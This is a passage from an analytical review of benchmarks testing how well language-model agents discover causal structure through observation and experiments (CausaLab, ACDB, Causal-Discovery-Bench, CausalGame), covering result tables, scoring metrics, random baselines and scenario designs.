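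With interventions alone on four variables, GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly in all 50 runs after at most three interventions, yet it scored only 0.34 on the coefficients of the frequency equation. It could hardly have made 50 exact predictions from equations that were mostly wrong. Its precision, recall and coefficient score are all about one third, which is what would happen if a third of the runs ended with a good hypothesis in the log and the rest with an empty or outdated one. Yang and colleagues' description of intervention alone as weak on both prediction and graph recovery is true of GPT-5-mini, which had an accuracy of 32% to 46% on four variables. For GPT-5.2-high, the low F1 with interventions alone more likely reflects a problem with the logs than a failure to discover anything.

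### Larger graphs and quadratic equations

In the main comparison, every agent had two records and the full budget of interventions. Each cell gives accuracy and edge F1.

| Variables (average number of arrows) | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5, thinking | GPT-5.2-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2.6) | 90%, 0.89 | 96%, 0.80 | 100%, 1.00 |
| 4 (4.5) | 48%, 0.79 | 52%, 0.60 | 94%, 0.96 |
| 5 (7.3) | 18%, 0.70 | 36%, 0.58 | 92%, 0.91 |
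| 6 (8.8) | 24%, 0.63 | 34%, 0.48 | 80%, 0.84 |
| 7 (10.3) | 16%, 0.52 | 36%, 0.39 | 64%, 0.75 |

At every size, Qwen3.5 predicted better than GPT-5-mini but recovered less of the graph. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3.5 had a lower F1 at every size.

GPT-5.2-high fell to 64% accuracy at seven variables, where its graphs had an average SHD of 4.8. It still found most of the arrows into the frequency (F1 0.92) and mainly missed arrows between other properties. The drop is more likely due to errors in keeping track of measurements, as in the tracking test, than to a shortage of experiments, because the experiment budget grows with the graph. The prompt requires the agent to copy all earlier measurements into every reply, which at seven variables can mean 26 rows of seven numbers. The agent then has to calculate coefficients from them in text. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the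 agent a calculator or a data table that updates itself.

Yang and colleagues also kept the 50 four-variable graphs and made the equations quadratic, so that each parent contributes a term in $p^2$ as well as one in $p$. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 24%. Its score for the coefficients of the frequency equation fell from 0.59 to 0.25, while edge F1 fell only from 0.79 to 0.74. They conclude that the model can still recover the graph but not the quantitative law. This seems right, and we would expect it if calculation is the weak point, because each arrow now has two unknown coefficients instead of one.

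Two other variations affected accuracy and F1 differently. When a hidden disturbance shifted some of the properties after each intervention, accuracy stayed between 40% and 54%, but F1 dropped to between 0.61 and 0.70. Accuracy was 26% to 40% when the disturbance could also shift the frequency. In the second variation, the frequency could itself affect other properties. The graphs had as many arrows as before, but fewer of them pointed at the frequency. Accuracy rose from 48% to 56% on four variables and from 24% to 36% on six, while F1 fell to 0.61 and 0.39, respectively. Accuracy can rise while F1 falls because predicting the frequency depends on the few arrows that point at it, while edge F1 depends on every arrow in the graph.

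### Interventions that someone else chose

GPT-5-mini usually chose its own experiments, but in one test Yang and colleagues gave it a series of interventions and results that they had selected so that few graphs would fit.

| Variables | Interventions | Accuracy | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | chosen by the model | 48% | 0.79 |
| 4 | supplied | 90% | 0.73 |
| 6 | chosen by the model | 24% | 0.63 |
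| 6 | supplied | 44% | 0.57 |

Accuracy nearly doubled on both sizes. Yang and colleagues give more weight to the small fall in F1, and conclude that good data cannot replace the structural knowledge a model gains by choosing its own experiments. They cite a similar result for black-box programs, where queries chosen by another agent could not replace a model's own.

The F1 scores support this only weakly, since they fell by about 0.06 with one run per graph. The supplied results also contained about as much information on the graph as any series of results could, so the model must have failed to extract or report it. Part of the reason may be that an agent that experiments is asked to update its list of arrows after every intervention, while an agent that receives all the results at once has fewer occasions to do so. Revealing the supplied results one at a time, with an update after each,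 would separate the effect of choosing interventions from the effect of repeated prompting.

With better data, GPT-5-mini predicted four-variable systems almost as well as GPT-5.2-high did with its own experiments. Much of the gap between the two models on these systems may therefore come from the quality of their experiments.

### Unspent budget and the verification step

GPT-5-mini used only about half of its allowed interventions on graphs with four and five variables. Yang and colleagues list stopping too early among its main weaknesses, and they write on the project page that agents stop experimenting long before they should.

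But half the budget is more than the task requires. In matrix form, with the arrows' weights in W and the starting values in b, the linear system is

$$x = b + Wx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = (I - W)^{-1} b.$$

Shifting the starting value of one property reveals one column of $(I - W)^{-1}$, which lists the total effect of that property on everything else. Shifting each property once gives every column except the frequency's, which is already known because the frequency affects nothing. A program can then invert the matrix to get W, which contains every arrow and its strength. In the example with radiation, the total effect of R on F is 6 per unit. The route through T accounts for all of it (2 × 3 = 6), so the direct effect is 0.

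So k − 1 well-chosen interventions, a quarter of the budget, are enough. An agent that uses half the budget has made twice as many as it needs, unless it wasted some. Successful and failed runs also left about the same amount unused, so stopping earlier can't explain why some failed. Allowing more interventions didn't help much either. With four variables and three records, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 60% with no interventions and 62%, 64%, 66% and 58% with limits of 3, 6, 12 and 24.

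The logs provide stronger evidence. In successful runs, the final hypotheses matched 90.8% of the data the agents had collected, compared with 45.6% in failed runs. Some difference is inevitable, because an equation that gets the reactor crystal wrong will usually get earlier crystals wrong too. But the lower figure means that agents in failed runs often submitted answers that contradicted data they already had. These agents didn't check their answers against the data, and further experiments would have given them more data without fixing that.

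Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check its final hypothesis against its data before committing to it. Accuracy on four variables rose from 48% to 60%, but those six extra successes in 50 runs could be luck, and 20 runs still failed. On the project page, CausaLab's creators attribute the gap to the models' behaviour rather than to a limit on their ability. GPT-5.2-high scored 94% on the same graphs without the extra step, which suggests that ability matters too, because a check only helps an agent that can find and correct the error it reveals.

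Models do stop too early on some other tasks. *Failing to Explore* (2026) had them search for good solutions in environments with easy but inferior ones placed near the start. The models often settled for these and made poor use of extra budget, and programs of a few lines did better. Karim and Keon (2026) found the opposite mistake in *Explore or Confirm?*, which simulated a laboratory that screens candidates with noisy measurements. Three of the five models spent most of their budget retesting candidates they had already measured, while another trusted single readings too much. Those three retested less when they had a list of untried candidates. In CausaLab's standard version, repeating a measurement would reveal nothing new, so excessive retesting has less chance to appear.

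### When a missing arrow matters

Yang and colleagues conclude that a correct prediction is not enough to show that a model has recovered the mechanism. Two studies of planetary motion support the same conclusion. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted orbits accurately, but whose outputs implied a nonsensical force law. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a model given a long stretch of an orbit learned to fit ellipses, and it learned something like Newton's law only when it was limited to the last two positions.

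In its observation-only runs, GPT-5.2-high had the right law for the frequency and left the other laws blank, unlike the orbit models, which made good predictions from a wrong law. Causal Discovery Bench offers a closer parallel to lucky prediction. Liu and colleagues found that two weak models sometimes named exactly the right causes despite having almost no evidence to identify them.

Whether a low edge F1 is a failure depends on what the agent could have found out and what someone wants to do with the answer. An agent that has only records does its job well if it lists the arrows it can establish and predicts the frequency correctly. Deb and colleagues' ACDB also scores answers on what observation can establish, which would be a fairer test of such an agent. An agent with 20 interventions could find the whole graph, since five would reveal every arrow among six variables. GPT-5.2-high's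 F1 of 0.80 with interventions is therefore a shortfall, while its 0.47 from records alone isn't.

The missing arrows would matter if someone wanted to change the frequency. In the example, raising the reactor crystal's radiation by 10 would raise its frequency from 260 to 320, but an agent that knows only T→F would have no reason to expect any change. CausaLab never tests this, because the agent sees all of the reactor crystal's properties unaltered. If the agent instead had to predict the frequency after one of those properties was changed, without seeing how the others responded, it would often give the wrong number with only half the graph.

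## Two benchmarks with limited experiments: ACDB and Causal-Discovery-Bench

ACDB (September 2026) and Causal-Discovery-Bench (November 2026) supply small, noisy samples, unlike CausaLab's standard version, so a model has to judge whether an apparent effect is real as well as choose its experiments. In ACDB, the model must infer the whole graph from a limited number of experiments. In Causal-Discovery-Bench, it has to identify only the direct causes of one outcome, but every sample it uses counts against it.

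### ACDB's hidden systems and scores

Every ACDB system has linear equations, Gaussian noise and no hidden variables. Each arrow has a strength between 0.5 and 2, positive or negative. The six levels differ in the size of the graph, the amount of data and the budget:

| Level | Variables | Arrows | Share of pairs with an arrow | Rows observed | Rows per experiment | Spare experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
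| 0 | 4 | 5 | 83% | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 60% | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 60% | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 43% | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 60% | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 43% | 15 | 10 | 0 |

For each system, a program computes the smallest set of single-variable interventions that would determine every causal direction that observation alone cannot. The budget is the number of interventions in that set plus the spare experiments in the last column.

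The solver can observe, intervene or submit a graph. Observing always returns the same table of data. Intervening sets one variable to a chosen value and returns new rows. Submitting a graph ends the session. Unlike in CausaLab, the graph may contain undirected lines as well as arrows, so a solver can report a link without guessing its direction.

Deb and colleagues score each submission in three layers. The observational layer covers only the links and arrows that passive data can establish. The graph layer compares the submission with the true graph by edge F1, which they call directed F1, and by SHD. In SHD, an undirected line where the true graph has an arrow counts as one error. The efficiency layer divides the size of the smallest sufficient set of interventions by the number the solver used and caps the result at 100%. A solver that needed two interventions and used four scores 50%.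 One that used none scores 100%, so a high efficiency score may mean only that the solver didn't experiment.

### Scores close to guessing

Deb and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight systems per level. The models read the data as a table in the prompt and could not run code, although in some runs they had functions for correlations and independence tests. The main baseline is a short program that runs the PC algorithm on the observed rows, then intervenes on the variable with the most undirected lines by setting it to 3 above its average. If a neighbour's average moves by more than 0.5, the program points the arrow at that neighbour. Otherwise, it points the arrow at the variable it changed. This method is "greedy" because it picks the variable that looks best at each step, without planning ahead.

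| Solver | Precision | Recall | Directed F1 | SHD | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with the greedy rule | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 | 89.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 | 97.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 with statistical functions | 46.0% | 22.7% | 28.0% | 8.06 | 100% |
| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with statistical functions | 48.0% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 6.58 | 100% |

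The random program is given only the number of variables. It puts them in a random order and draws a random number of arrows, all from earlier variables to later ones. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than this program on directed F1.

Deb and colleagues conclude that PC commits to too few arrows and the language models to too many. The SHD figures support this conclusion for links. Subtracting missed and misdirected arrows from each solver's SHD leaves roughly two false links per graph for Sonnet, four for GPT-5.4 and almost none for PC.

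Access to statistical functions lowered directed F1 for both models, which ran fewer experiments and submitted fewer arrows when they had it. Experiments didn't reliably help either. Sonnet scored 36.1% when it could only observe and 31.7% when it could also intervene. The gap was largest at level 5, but even there it could be due to chance (p = 0.20).

### Why dense graphs reward guessing

In a dense graph, most pairs of variables have an arrow between them, so a random arrow has a good chance of landing on a real link. Suppose there are M pairs, k of them have an arrow, and a solver submits m random arrows. Each falls on a linked pair with probability k/M and points the right way half the time, so the solver gets mk/2M arrows right on average. Its expected F1 is

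$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \frac{2\cdot mk/2M}{m+k} = \frac{mk}{M(m+k)}.$$

With five variables and six arrows, M is 10 and k is 6, so six random arrows score 30% on average. If only three of the ten pairs had an arrow, three random arrows would score 15%. Averaging the formula over every m from 0 to 10 gives 24.1% for the six-arrow graphs, almost exactly what Deb and colleagues measured for their random program at those levels.

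Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, derives the equivalent formula for undirected links, where the expected score is twice as high. In one example, the true graph has eight of the ten possible links among five variables. Random graphs with seven links had a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75, which would be considered good results in many papers.

The formula also shows that a solver with no information should join every pair of nodes, because F1 grows with m. ACDB's random program is therefore not the best guesser. A complete graph with its nodes in random order has an expected score of k/(M + k), which averages 36.3% over the six levels. The table compares this average with the scores of the solvers that could intervene.

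| Level | PC with the greedy rule | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Every pair joined, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.1% | 29.4% | 28.5% | 45.5% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 28.4% | 24.1% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 30.7% | 36.9% | 27.6% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 48.9% | 29.7% | 20.6% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 33.6% | 15.0% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 31.9% | 21.6% | 30.0% |

Sonnet beat the PC program at levels 2 and 5, where data are scarcest. But its scores there are about what the complete random graph would get, so they aren't evidence that it performs better with small samples. Its score of 36.1% from observation alone is also no better than the complete graph's average.

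SHD penalises this kind of guessing, since the complete graph would average 9.6 errors. However, it rewards an empty answer, which would average 6.8 and so beat both models when they worked from raw data. Only the PC program beats both trivial answers on both measures. Sonnet may still have learned something from the data, because a random arrow is right 29% of the time on average and Sonnet's arrows were right 35% of the time. (The random program's precision of 35% in the table seems to include empty graphs, counted as 100% precise.)

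Deb and colleagues correct this by making the graphs sparser. At most a third of the pairs now have an arrow, except at the introductory level, which lowers the random program's score from 23.6% to 16.9%. They haven't yet run the language models on these graphs, so the correction applies to the next version of the benchmark and not to the published scores. They therefore call the paper "a benchmark audit and calibration report" and warn against reading it as evidence that models can solve the task. They also tested only two models, with one prompt design each.

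Even on sparse graphs, scores should be compared with a random baseline. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) uses a stricter baseline than ACDB does. For each graph the tested method produces, a program draws a random graph with the same number of arrows and checks whether it is at least as close to the true graph. The same check would show whether ACDB's models choose their arrows well, regardless of how many they submit.

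### Clues in the variances

ACDB's data may also contain a clue that has little to do with causal reasoning. In the sleep example, the variances along the chain were 1, 2 and 3, because each variable inherits the variation of its causes and adds noise of its own. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) simulated linear systems with the same range of arrow strengths as ACDB. On average, more than 94% of the causal paths led from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Rescaling every variable to the same variance removes this pattern, but Deb and colleagues don't mention doing so.

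A program could exploit this by joining every pair of variables and pointing each arrow at the one with the higher variance. If it oriented every true arrow correctly, its directed F1 would average 73%, so it would need to orient only 59% of them correctly to match the PC program's 42.7%. Variance estimates from 15 rows are unreliable, so the share it got right would be well below 94%. But random guessing would get 50% right, so this crude rule might beat every solver in the paper. It would be an easy baseline to add.

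A related problem is that ACDB's description lists a single noise variance for each level. Equal noise variances were enough to identify the chain in the sleep example, and Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, proved that they are enough to identify the graph in linear Gaussian systems generally. Deb and colleagues treat the set of Markov equivalent graphs as the limit of what observation can reveal, but that limit holds only for solvers that ignore the equal variances, as PC does. On dense five-variable graphs with 100 rows, Peters and Bühlmann's method had an average SHD of 1.2, against 2.9 for PC, with a reversed arrow counted as two errors. PC's score is therefore a useful reference point for ACDB, but probably not close to the best possible score.

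### Direct and total effects

Causal-Discovery-Bench tests whether a language model can identify which variables affect an outcome Y directly, and by how much. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the total effect of X on Y as the change in Y when an experimenter sets X and lets everything else respond. The direct effect is the change in Y when the experimenter changes X and holds all other variables fixed. The two can have opposite signs. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis.

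Opposing effects can also cancel out. Suppose

$$X_2 = X_1 + N_2, \qquad Y = 2X_1 - 2X_2 + N_Y.$$

The arrow from X₁ to X₂ has strength 1, the one from X₂ to Y has strength −2, and the one from X₁ to Y has strength 2. In a linear system, the total effect of one variable on another is the product of the strengths along each route, added up over all routes. The total effect of X₁ on Y is therefore 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0. If an experimenter raises X₁ by 1 and does nothing else, X₂ also rises by 1. Y gains 2 directly from X₁ and loses 2 through X₂, so it does not change, even though X₁ is a direct cause of Y. If the experimenter also holds X₂ fixed, Y rises by 2.

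Observed correlations are just as misleading, because X₁ and Y are uncorrelated in this system. Peters and Bühlmann simulated a system with the same kind of cancellation, and the PC algorithm returned the wrong graph in all 100 runs. However, regressing Y on both X₁ and X₂ recovers the strengths 2 and −2 from observational data alone.

Exact cancellation has probability zero in Causal-Discovery-Bench because the program draws strengths from a continuous range. The opposite mistake, listing an indirect cause of Y as a direct cause, is more common.

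### Buying data in Causal-Discovery-Bench

The benchmark imitates an online service that runs A/B tests. Its variables have random strings as names, and the strengths of the causal arrows vary slightly between individuals in the simulated population. An agent can buy observations or experiments. For an experiment, the agent chooses which variables to set and two sets of values for them, and the simulator splits the sampled individuals into two groups, one for each set. Experiments cost more per individual than observations. The agent can check its remaining budget before it submits its answer.

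Liu and colleagues set the budget by pricing a sensible plan: buy some observations, use them to narrow down the candidates, then run one controlled experiment on each that remains. To detect an effect of size δ with 80% probability when the noise has variance σ², they allow

$$n = \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

individuals per group. This is usually a small number, with a median of 6.6. The default budget is five times the price of the plan. A program that follows a similar plan found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials at the default budget, but in only 79 of 300 at a fifth of it.

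The 13 models come from five companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (with and without extended thinking), Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1; GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra; Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview; DeepSeek V4 Pro; and Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max. All effects were linear in 3,802 of the 6,727 runs. In the other 2,925, the direct effects on Y followed curves, and the agent knew the six possible families of curve but not which one applied.

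### Charging each error to a level

Liu and colleagues divide the task into four abilities: designing an experiment that isolates a direct effect, testing every candidate, using large enough samples, and reaching a conclusion when the evidence conflicts. Their program attributes each wrong answer about a candidate to the earliest point at which the agent's evidence fell short. By this count, failures in the first three abilities, grouped as experimental design, account for 94.4% of the errors in linear systems and 84.5% in nonlinear ones.

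The paper describes these as errors that occur before the agent has made any comparison that identifies the effect. That is slightly too strong, because about 11% of the linear errors come from controlled experiments with too few samples. The largest group, 62%, consists of candidates the agent ran no experiment on.

Attributing each error to the earliest failure can overstate how many errors better design would prevent. Suppose an agent gathers no usable evidence on 80 of 100 candidates and gets all of them wrong. It gathers good evidence on the other 20 but misreads it for half of them. The program would attribute 80 of the 90 errors, or 89%, to design. But if the agent gathered good evidence on all 100 candidates and still misread it for half of them, 50 errors would remain. The percentages show where agents failed first, but fixing that failure would not necessarily remove the same percentage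 of errors.

Liu and colleagues tested for hidden mistakes in inference by giving Sonnet 4.6 evidence from an experiment on every candidate in 15 systems. It named exactly the right causes in 14 systems when the experiments held all other candidates fixed, and in nine when the other candidates could change in response. The 14 successes suggest that Sonnet rarely misreads clean evidence, so this kind of inflation is probably small for that model. Chen and colleagues found something similar in ACED, where agents that try a working repair almost always recommend it.

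But the supplied experiments allow only the easiest kind of inference. Each one settles the question about its own candidate, so the agent doesn't have to combine results. The gap between 14 and nine is also uncertain. Both conditions used the same 15 systems, and even the most favourable pattern of successes gives a p-value of about 0.06.

The pooled percentages mostly describe Sonnet 4.6, which made 2,876 of the 3,091 linear errors listed in Liu and colleagues' breakdown. GPT-5.6 Terra made the next most errors, and its design share is 85.8%.

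### Data that agents had but didn't analyse

A bigger problem with the design share is that the program counts only experiments as evidence, so it records a candidate as never tested if the agent judged it from observations. But Causal-Discovery-Bench has no hidden variables, so observations can be enough, as the regression in the cancelling example shows.

To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues ran suitable regressions on the observations each agent had collected. If the regression gave the right answer about a candidate the agent had got wrong, they reclassified the error as a failure to use evidence the agent already had.

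| Earliest failure (linear systems) | Counting experiments only | Counting observations too |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate never tested | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| No evidence that isolates the effect | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Sample too small | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Had the evidence but didn't use it | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Submitted while still unresolved | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| **Design share (top three rows)** | **94.0%** | **31.3%** |

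The left column totals 94.0% rather than 94.4% because some runs had no stored observations. Liu and colleagues treat the right column as the largest possible correction, since the agents never ran these regressions and some may have been right by luck. But luck can't explain much of the change. About 80% of the linear runs with stored observations contained enough data, and in those runs the regressions corrected 2,780 of the agents' 2,950 errors. For nonlinear systems, 68% of the runs had enough data.

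So the agents usually had enough data, even though they designed few useful experiments. These findings are compatible because an agent can isolate a direct effect either by holding the other variables fixed in an experiment or by adjusting for them in a calculation. In most of the errors, the agents did neither, so "experimental design" is too narrow a name for the failure.

The interface also affects whether an agent should run experiments. Without extra tools, an agent can buy data, check its budget and submit, but it can run a regression only by working through the numbers in text. A controlled experiment requires only the difference between two averages, so running one is clearly the better plan for such an agent, and it's fair to call it a design error not to. If the agent can run code, the same observations would settle most of the candidates. A program that only bought observations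 and adjusted for other variables found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials. At the same budget, the program that ran experiments succeeded in 79. Six language models together succeeded in 16 of 48 runs on the same systems, with a median budget 8.6 times as large.

### Larger budgets, tools and instructions

Liu and colleagues next varied the budget in linear systems, apparently with Sonnet 4.6 alone. Multiplying it by 125 raised the share of runs with exactly the right causes from 17% to 78%. The agent ran controlled experiments only at the largest budget, and in only 15% of runs there. It used the extra budget to test more candidates. Candidates it had never tested accounted for 90% of the errors at the smallest budget and none at the largest. Only 16 errors remained at the largest budget, and 81% of them came from experiments that left other variables free.

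Accuracy could reach 78% with almost no controlled experiments partly because many of the graphs don't require them. If no candidate affects Y through another candidate, total and direct effects are the same, and a simple experiment gives the right answer. Uncontrolled experiments accounted for 1% of the errors in such graphs and 44% in graphs with indirect routes. Liu and colleagues also count controlled experiments strictly. Their rule requires every other candidate to stay fixed, although their derivation requires this only for variables on a route from the candidate to Y. If the cancelling example also had unrelated variables, an agent could still learn the direct effect of X₁ by holding only X₂ fixed, but the program would apparently not count the experiment as controlled.

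With four basic statistical functions, the agent did better at the smallest budget than it did without them at 125 times that budget, because the functions let it use the observations. This is strong evidence that calculation was a large part of the difficulty. A set of tools for checking causal structure made no difference, which Liu and colleagues suggest was because the agent had no conclusion to check.

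In ACDB, by contrast, statistical functions didn't help. They test one relationship at a time, so the model still has to combine many results into a graph, much as it does in Corr2Cause. An agent in Causal-Discovery-Bench needs to find only the causes of one outcome, and a single regression can often identify them. In the nonlinear systems, a curve-fitting tool gave the clearest gain, reducing the median error in the estimated effects from 0.094 to 0.076. With all sixteen tools, the error was 0.102.

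Limiting the size of each purchase also raised accuracy, from 21% to 64%, and the share of runs with a controlled experiment, from 22% to 73%. The best limit was seven individuals, close to the number the formula gives. Without a limit, agents apparently spent too much on a few large samples and had too little left for other candidates.

The agents received a written five-step procedure for screening the candidates and then testing each one with the others held fixed. In linear systems, three models that had previously run no controlled experiments now averaged 2.7 to 4.5 per run, and named exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can supply the behaviour but not the ability, because GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without being told to, scored 100%. But the other two models that ran proper experiments unprompted scored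 60% and 53%, lower than two of the three instructed models. The comparison shows that GPT-6 Astra is very good at this task, but it is weak evidence that instructions can't supply the ability.

The nonlinear results show how much the models differ. In this table, an error of 0 means that the model estimated every direct effect perfectly. For a linear effect, the error is the error in the estimated slope.

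| Model | Controlled experiments per run (median) | Error | Experiments with the procedure | Error with the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 0.051 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 | 0.055 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 10 | 0.070 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 0.074 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 0.083 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0.090 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 0.105 | – | – |
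| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 0.120 | – | – |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1 | 0.598 | 7 | 0.162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 0 | 0.445 | 8 | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.503 | 9 | 0.246 |

Eight of these models routinely ran controlled experiments without being told to. The prompt for nonlinear systems described the possible curves, which may have encouraged more careful experiments, but Sonnet 4.6 got the same descriptions and still ran no controlled experiments. The main failure in the linear results therefore seems specific to certain models, mainly the one Liu and colleagues tested most. Sonnet 5, a later model in the same line, typically ran eight controlled experiments and had about a sixth of Sonnet 4.6's error.

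## CausalGame: experiments on data distorted by hidden causes and selection

In ACDB and Causal-Discovery-Bench, the data are noisy, but the samples are unbiased and no important variable is hidden. In most CausalGame scenarios, by contrast, Chen and colleagues start the agent with records that over-represent survivors or conceal a common cause, and in one they also add measurement errors. Their July 2026 results cover 30 models, up from 16 in their earliest version.

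The agent designs drones to cross a hostile canyon. It gives each of seven components (engine, wing, body, cockpit, antenna, camera and gun) a defence value from 0 to 50. According to CausalGame's *Documentation*, the agent can fly 200 drones in up to ten deployments, and it sees damage only on the drones that survive. It then submits one design, and the simulator flies 1,000 copies. To win, the agent needs 75% of them to survive, or 55% in one scenario. It also writes a report explaining its design. Six of the 14 scenarios are versions of the Antenna Trap, seven are versions of the Deployment Zone Trap, and one is about weather.

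### The Antenna Trap

Storms occur on 80% of flights and damage the antenna. A working antenna emits a signal that the enemy detects, and the drone usually doesn't survive the fight that follows. A drone with a broken antenna emits no signal and has a good chance of getting home. *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article by MBZUAI, the university that led the project, explains that the survivors therefore tend to have damaged antennas. An agent that sees only survivors may conclude that the antenna needs more armour, but armour keeps the antenna working, so fewer drones come back.

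The article compares this to the story of Abraham Wald, a statistician who supposedly told the US military to put armour where returning bombers had no bullet holes, because planes hit in those places had not returned. Wald did write memoranda on the subject, which a research centre published as Wald (1980). But according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the only other evidence is two short, vague mentions in a memoir. The game also differs from the story in that armour on the drone's antenna does harm, whereas armour over the bombers' bullet holes would just have been wasted.

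The antenna starts with 50 health points. If a storm does raw damage d and the antenna's defence value is x, the health left is

$$H = \max\bigl(0,\; 50 - d + \min(3.5x,\; 0.8d)\bigr).$$

The chance of detection is p + 0.75H/50 while the antenna emits and 0.3p once it is silent, where p is a base rate. For a storm with d = 50, this gives:

| Antenna defence | Health left | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
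| 0 | 0 | 0.3p |
| 5 | 17.5 | p + 26 points |
| 10 | 35 | p + 53 points |
| 12 or more | 40 | p + 60 points |

Above 12, extra armour makes no difference in such a storm, so any difference an agent sees between values of 20 and 40 will be almost entirely due to chance. This seems to have happened in one of two sessions that Chen and colleagues show on the project page. The agent never tried a value below 20 and settled on 40 after a batch in which 60% of the drones survived, but only 34.4% survived the final test. In the other session, on a different version of the game, the agent first flew the default design again. That design had a 100% survival rate in the archive, but only 40% of the new drones survived. The agent then set the antenna's defence to 0, which raised survival to 85%, and its final design reached 92.6%.

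The second agent was not misled because the distortion is in the archive. The results of new deployments include whether each drone survived, and the agent chooses the design itself, so a direct trial avoids the selection effect. An agent can therefore win without knowing why its design works. A textbook experiment for seven components would fit the budget exactly. It uses eight deployments of 25 drones. Each component is set high in four deployments and low in the other four, and its settings are balanced against those of every other component. Each effect is then estimated by comparing 100 drones with the other 100. The standard error is about 7 points, which is small next to an effect as large as the antenna's.

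### The Deployment Zone Trap

In London in the 1850s, William Farr found that cholera killed fewer people at higher elevations and wrongly concluded that altitude protected them. The cause was contaminated water, which was more common lower down. In the game, each drone flies in one of five zones. The zone determines both its altitude, which the agent sees, and the level of electromagnetic interference, which it doesn't. Interference makes the mission fail by cutting off communication. Because the low zones have the most interference, low-flying drones fail more often, and an agent may waste effort on a stronger engine. The zone is a confounder, and altitude has no effect.

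This family adds a shield as an eighth component, and most versions also let the agent choose one of five extra modules. Only one module, the signal filter, reduces interference. If E is the interference in a zone, s the shield's defence value and m the module's effect (0.55 for the filter and 0 for the others), then

$$E' = E\,\bigl(1 - \min(0.015s + m,\; 0.95)\bigr), \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \max\bigl(0,\; 1.5(E' - 0.1)\bigr).$$

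In a zone where E is 0.6, the failure rates from interference are:

| Shield | Signal filter | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 75% |
| 25 | no | 41% |
| 0 | yes | 26% |
| 50 | no | 8% |
| 25 | yes | 0% |

The fourth row is a problem for the test because an agent that knows nothing about interference and sets every component to 50 will also set the shield to 50. Chen and colleagues tried this design and found that it wins four of the six versions with modules, at about 78% survival.

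### Measurement error and changing weather

The weather scenario adds random error to the weather readings, about 20% in rain and 5% in clear conditions. The error changes the readings the agent sees but doesn't affect the drones. Random error in measuring a cause makes its effect look weaker. For example, if the errors vary as much as the true values do, a fitted line will have half the true slope. The errors are larger in bad weather, so the relationship will look weakest there.

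The same scenario also changes the weather between exploration and the final test. The share of flights in storms drops from 70% to 30%. Armour on the antenna helps in storms but hurts in clear weather, so the best setting during exploration is a bad one in the final test. The published prompt templates don't mention such a change, so even an agent that had fully worked out the mechanism would have to guess the weather in the final test. According to the published equations, it could hedge with an antenna value of 15, which works equally well in both kinds of weather and lets up to 65% of the drones return.

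No other scenario has measurement error, so the results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the error and how much from the change in weather.

### How the designers find the best design

Since Chen and colleagues know the equations, they can calculate the best design. For each scenario they look for the design a with the highest expected survival,

$$r^{*} = \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{U}\bigl[Y(a, U)\bigr],$$

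where U stands for the random inputs, such as the weather, and Y is 1 if a drone survives and 0 if it doesn't. They then fly fleets of 1,000 drones to check the result, which agrees with the calculation to within two or three points. The optimum is about 82% for the Antenna Trap, with the antenna at 0. It is about 80% for the Deployment Zone Trap, with a shield of 25 and the filter, and about 78% for the weather scenario, with the antenna near 8.

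However, these figures aren't true upper limits. The winning session on the project page reached 92.6% in the basic Antenna Trap, and with 1,000 drones, luck accounts for only about one percentage point. Another winning session, by GPT-OSS-120B, also set the antenna to 0 but chose different engine and cockpit values and reached 82.5%. The other components evidently matter too, and the calculation may have held them fixed.

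### Survival rates of 30 models

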